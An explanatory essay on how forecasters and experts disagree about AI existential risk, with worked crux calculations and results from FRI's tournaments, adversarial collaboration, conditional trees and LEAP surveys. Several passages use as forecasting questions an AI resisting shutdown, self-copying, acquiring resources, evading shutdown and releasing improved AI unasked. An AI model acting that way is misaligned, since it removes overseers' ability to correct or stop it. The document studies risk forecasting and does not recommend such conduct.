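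Tests with language models offer little support for asking them to reason in formal steps. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried dozens of prompts on several models. Most made almost no difference. Reminding models to consider how often similar events happen helped slightly. Forecasts got clearly worse when models were told to use Bayesian reasoning, which means starting with a probability and updating it for each piece of evidence. The study did not directly test conditional chains, and the models are now old.

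None of this research involved an outcome like human extinction, where nobody can check the answer. The research gives no strong reason to prefer Carlsmith's multiplied 5% to a figure he might have stated directly. The case for using his steps to compare people is stronger, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone's total is right. Even if Wallace and the engineer were both badly wrong about the risk, their answers would still show that they disagree about timelines and warnings.

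Comparing people's estimates requires that they understand the steps in the same way. An anonymous computer scientist who reviewed the report gave disempowerment less than a 0.1% chance of being a catastrophe, possibly after misreading the question. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers because "strategic awareness" could mean two things. The superforecasters put step 6 at 40%, while Carlsmith put it at 95%. This gap may reflect different views of what makes the future valuable, which better forecasts of AI would not change.

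## Finding which belief causes a disagreement

Carlsmith's steps helped explain why two reviewers with the same total disagreed, because both had answered the same questions. People who haven't divided the risk into the same steps can look for the source of a disagreement by making conditional forecasts about a single event. Each person estimates how likely the event is, and how high the risk would be with and without it. Anyone can then work out how far apart the two people should expect to be once they know whether the event happened. If knowing would bring them much closer, whether the event happens is a good crux, meaning a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main point in dispute.

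### The crux calculation

In this invented example, Amira puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20% and Bram puts it at 1%. Event Q occurs if, by 2030, an AI system in ordinary use resists being switched off.

| | Chance of Q | Risk if Q happens | Risk if it doesn't | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | 50% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Bram | 10% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 1% |
| Gap in risk | | 28.1 points | 9.1 points | 19 points |

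Amira and Bram disagree about how likely Q is, so the calculation uses the simplest compromise, the average of their estimates, which is 30%. They should then expect a gap of 0.3 × 28.1 + 0.7 × 9.1, or about 15 percentage points. That is about 4 points less than the present gap, so Q accounts for roughly a fifth of their dispute.

If Q happened, though, Amira and Bram would disagree more than they do now, because Amira would go up to 30% and Bram would hardly move. The expected gap shrinks because Q probably won't happen, and if it doesn't, Amira would drop to 10%.

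As long as Amira stays above Bram either way, the reduction in the gap is

(*q*₁ − *q*)*d*₁ + (*q* − *q*₂)*d*₂

Here *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the probabilities that Amira and Bram give Q, and *q* is the compromise. Q would add *d*₁ points to Amira's risk estimate and *d*₂ to Bram's, so the reduction is 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 points. If they agreed on Q's probability, the reduction would be zero, however much Q mattered to Amira. The remaining gap comes from the different risks they see in the same world. Amira puts the risk in a world without Q at 10% and Bram puts it at 0.9%, so they should next discuss what could go wrong in that world.

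The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has done most of the work on finding such cruxes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) gives an example of a nearly perfect one. Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. In 2030 they would know whether it had happened, and they would agree almost completely about the risk.

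FRI's calculation combines the two people's odds for Q by taking their geometric mean, which for Amira and Bram gives 25% instead of the simple calculation's 30%. It also measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale, because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

A related measure, the value of information, shows how much one person expects to learn from a question. If *p* is the person's present estimate of the risk, *p*₁ the estimate if Q happens and *p*₀ the estimate if it doesn't, the value is

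*q* × *D*(*p*₁, *p*) + (1 − *q*) × *D*(*p*₀, *p*)

where *q* is now that person's own probability for Q, and *D*(*x*, *p*) = *x* log(*x*/*p*) + (1 − *x*) log((1 − *x*)/(1 − *p*)). FRI divides this by the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The result is the share of the person's uncertainty that the question should remove, which is about 6.5% for Amira and 0.7% for Bram.

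### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI first tried to narrow disagreements through discussion. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast the dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Roughly half were experts on these subjects, and the rest were superforecasters. They forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with FRI, explains that the four stages were meant to encourage accurate predictions, and participants could also earn rewards for persuasive arguments.

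| Median estimate for AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (at least 10% of people die within five years) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

After months of discussion, the experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters', and neither group had persuaded the other much. Scott Alexander suggested in *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that they had too little time to absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. Some worried participants were also out of practice at arguing with skeptics. Peter McCluskey wrote afterwards that he had spent so long on LessWrong that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent AI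 advances were hype.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, FRI tried again with fewer people and more time. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put AI extinction below 1% in the tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and FRI expected them to give more than 10%.

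Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. They read background material, argued on a forum and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's views. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

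Rosenberg and colleagues think misunderstanding was probably not the main problem, because each group could list most of the other's best arguments. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, Soares's point that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own first argument was the reverse, that many things have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

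The participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes that people could check by 2030. Participants spent up to ten minutes on each of the 33 most promising ones and about an hour on each of a few important questions. The best crux was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could acquire resources, plan how to copy themselves, and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory.

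Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both aliases), were the median pair on this question. Blake put the risk at 0.2% and would hardly change it either way. Yael put it at 22.9%, and would go up to 30.5% if METR found these abilities and down to 19.4% if it didn't. FRI calculated that learning the answer would close about 5% of their disagreement, or 1.2 of the 22.7 points between them. The arithmetic used for Amira and Bram gives about one point. As with Amira, the gap would shrink mainly because Yael would become less worried if METR didn't find the abilities.

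This was still the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, but it may be hard to settle. A reader on LessWrong asked the Forecasting Research Institute whether an AI would count as avoiding shutdown if its other copies started a replacement, or only if it could break into secured computing clusters, which would be much harder. Blake and Yael could see the same incident in 2029 and disagree about whether it counted.

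### Trust in people, and changes of mind

Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, each group expected to learn most from one about whether people like themselves had changed their minds. For sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster in 2030 would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For concerned participants, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, one of them Christiano, would say their estimates of the risk had halved. If at least three said so, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would stay the same.

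FRI set out to find checkable events but ended up with questions that share some weaknesses of a person-anchored scale, because the answers depend on how much respondents trust the people named. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that participants probably expected people with good judgment to change their minds because of new evidence, and were not promising to copy anyone. Participants shared that expectation but disagreed about who had good judgment.

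The forecasts were also unstable. One question was about two separate events in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people by 2030. Concerned participants' median risk estimate if this happened rose to 37% when they had ten minutes to answer, but fell to 17% when they had an hour. Perhaps they first thought about the danger and later about how governments would react. Answers also varied widely, with one person giving a 90% chance of catastrophe after such events and another giving 6%.

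Participants were not very good at predicting their own reactions either. Concerned forecasters often expected new AI policies to change their estimates only slightly, but when they lowered those estimates during the project, the reason they gave most often was growing attention from policymakers. The crux calculation relies on people's guesses about how they would react to news, so its 5% result is uncertain even if the arithmetic is right.

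### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being because of AI.

| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
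| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30% because medians don't add up the way one person's probabilities do. The sceptics did not think AI was safe. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The groups also agreed that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But when FRI asked what year AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

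Much of this difference is about takeoff speed, if that includes the time AI needs to gain influence as well as ability. Sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They thought robots would improve more slowly than software, and that AI might run short of useful training data. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Asking when AGI will arrive would not have revealed these differences.

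### Growing questions from interviews

FRI's third project, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), tried to improve the questions. It began with structured interviews with 21 AI experts and a few highly skilled generalist forecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. Each person described events that would greatly change their view of the risk, then said what they would want to know next if each event did or did not happen. The answers formed a tree in which later questions depended on earlier ones. Unlike Carlsmith's chain, the trees were meant to find questions worth asking, not to produce a total.

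The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts, and the researchers scored each question by its value of information about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. On average, the tree questions that would resolve in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. This is good evidence that interviews produce more informative questions than the usual way of choosing them, at least for superforecasters. It doesn't show that the questions would bring sceptics and worried experts closer together, because both groups could learn a lot from the answers and still disagree as much as before.

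Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public try the method on a forecasting website. Visitors forecast four of the most informative questions, then estimate the final risk under each possible answer. For precision, the final risk is defined as the chance that AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

### Near-term progress and long-term risk

The forecasts from the adversarial collaboration only partly fit the idea that disagreement about risk comes mainly from different expectations about AI progress. If it did, sceptics would expect slower progress over the next few years. The table gives each group's median probability.

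| Event | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| A milestone in AI coding by 2030 | 65% | 70% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems by 2030 | 10% | 20% |
| AI writes and releases better AI-writing software, unasked, by 2030 | 10% | 2% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown by 2030 | 25% | 1% |
| The US government requires testing before release by 2030 | 80% | 10% |
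| The world economy grows by more than 15% in one year by 2070 | 43% | 2% |

The sceptics were slightly more optimistic than the concerned group about AI's progress in coding and mathematics, but the two groups differed sharply on whether AI would act dangerously on its own and whether it would transform the economy. Results on many ordinary measures of progress would also do little to narrow the disagreement. If AI solved new mathematical problems, the median concerned participant would put the risk at 20% and the median sceptic at 0.12%, both close to what they already believed. AI has since solved such problems, and by the participants' forecasts this should have done little to settle the argument.

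The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. In 2022, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

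The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no correlation between how accurate people were in the short term and how much long-term risk they expected. Forecasters who had been right about AI's test scores were no more likely to be worried than those who had been wrong, so the experts' accuracy on such questions does not show that they were also closer to the truth about extinction.

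The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a more recent three-year project, surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it was set up to find out what these groups believe about AI and why, and its experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists. Because the same people answer repeatedly, FRI can also see whether their views converge.

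Experts and superforecasters have converged somewhat on how important AI will be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a scale of technological importance on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at 8 and agriculture is at 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups fell by about half.

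The groups also nearly agreed about AGI, which the survey defined as affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Both gave it an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, as judged by a majority of the panel. If it did arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably two years earlier than experts did, although they had been the more cautious group about AI progress in 2022.

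Neither group in LEAP was chosen for its views on risk, so their agreement doesn't show that worried and unworried people agree. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid.

These two numbers limit how much of a disagreement about risk can come from different expectations of near-term progress. If two people accept both numbers, but one is certain that progress will be slow and the other that it will be rapid, their estimates will be 2% and 10%, a factor of five apart. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration started a factor of 250 apart. The comparison is rough because they were forecasting a more extreme outcome. But for disagreement about progress before 2030 to explain most of their gap,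 their risk estimates would have to depend on the speed of progress far more than those of LEAP's median expert do.

### A general outlook, or the wrong questions

The gap may persist because people's beliefs about AI follow from their general outlook. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments about the future are usually wrong. The concerned group often started from the fact that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrives. Beliefs about AI alone can't explain why experts in the tournament also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters did to extinction from nuclear weapons and biological threats, though the difference was much larger for AI.

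If this is right, the one-line scale is partly justified. Someone who places himself near Yudkowsky would be reporting an outlook that shapes many of his other answers, which is consistent with Field's finding of two camps of experts. The dinner guest's "two-thirds" would be a vague description of a real outlook.

The adversarial collaboration makes this explanation look better than it should, though, because FRI recruited people only from the two ends of the range. Readers of FRI's summary also doubted that trust in theoretical arguments was part of a general outlook. One asked whether the concerned participants relied on such arguments for other subjects or only for AI. Another pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, since there are no past examples. If so, their reliance on theory could be a result of their view about AI rather than its cause.

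The participants' reactions to economic growth are harder to explain with a single outlook. Ten of the 22 thought that growth above 15% in one year would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. In the concerned group, six saw such growth as a good sign and five saw it as a bad one. Some people took it as evidence that humans could control very powerful AI, while others took it as evidence that dangerous AI was coming. Two people at the same place on a scale of worry could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same growth figures.

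The other explanation is that FRI has not found the right component questions yet. Its questions mostly had to resolve by 2030, while the main disagreement was about the decades and centuries afterwards. FRI also tested the cruxes one at a time, so nobody knows how much several surprising events together would change people's estimates. A sceptic who thinks the risk is 0.1% can't consistently expect news to change that estimate much. If the sceptic saw more than a 10% chance of news that would raise the estimate above 1%, the estimate would already have to be higher than 0.1%.

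People may also break the problem down in different ways. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* raises this as a criticism of comparing people by asking them all the same conditional questions. It suggests filling in another person's breakdown with one's own probabilities. A sceptic who did this with the concerned group's chain for survival might find out which step they themselves consider easy, even if they would never have used that chain.

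*Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper, broke down arguments about AI from Lex Fridman's podcast into definitions, facts, beliefs about causes and moral claims. It traced the disagreement about existential risk mainly to beliefs about causes, in particular whether designers determine how a complex system behaves or whether its behaviour emerges in ways they did not plan. This last question is close to the dispute over alignment difficulty, and much more specific than general optimism or pessimism.

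The second explanation seems stronger. The long-term forecasts point to two component questions: how long it takes to get from powerful AI to AI that dominates the world, and how well society responds in the meantime. The same issue came up in the 2026 LEAP survey, where optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a very large one. Superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions were also most optimistic about the steps where people could still stop the damage.

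However, nobody has shown that conditional forecasts on these questions would close most of the gap, and a person's general outlook could still influence how they expect society to respond. The lack of movement in eight weeks doesn't resolve this, because people rarely abandon a theory quickly, even when an experiment can test the point in dispute. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that someone had changed their beliefs, and another 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

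### Written discussions between two people

In a written one-to-one discussion, people can change the question as they go. *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes* (2023) is the transcript of a December 2022 Slack debate between Christiano and Gabriel Alfour, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture.

Alfour gave a "race to the bottom" among AI developers as one reason for his pessimism. Christiano asked whether he meant that companies would invest too little in alignment, that they would refuse to slow down, or something else. Christiano expected alignment to receive 5–50% of total investment, depending on how serious the risk looked. Alfour expected 1–5%, but he was more worried that money and time would not produce real progress. The disagreement had started with competition between companies but was now largely about tractability.

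FRI's list of events would probably have missed this. A forecast of alignment spending in 2030 could have shown the difference between 5–50% and 1–5%, but not that Alfour considered that difference secondary. Christiano could also correct Alfour's understanding of his views as they talked, which he had not done when Wentworth described how the two of them differed.

Both men worked on AI safety and took the danger seriously, so their discussion reveals little about why a superforecaster isn't worried. It also doesn't include the numbers needed to calculate how much of their disagreement each question explains. Asking both men to estimate the risk if alignment received 2% of AI investment, and again if it received 20%, would provide some of those numbers. If Alfour gave almost the same estimate twice, more spending would do little to reassure him, and the two could then discuss what the money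 would have to buy.
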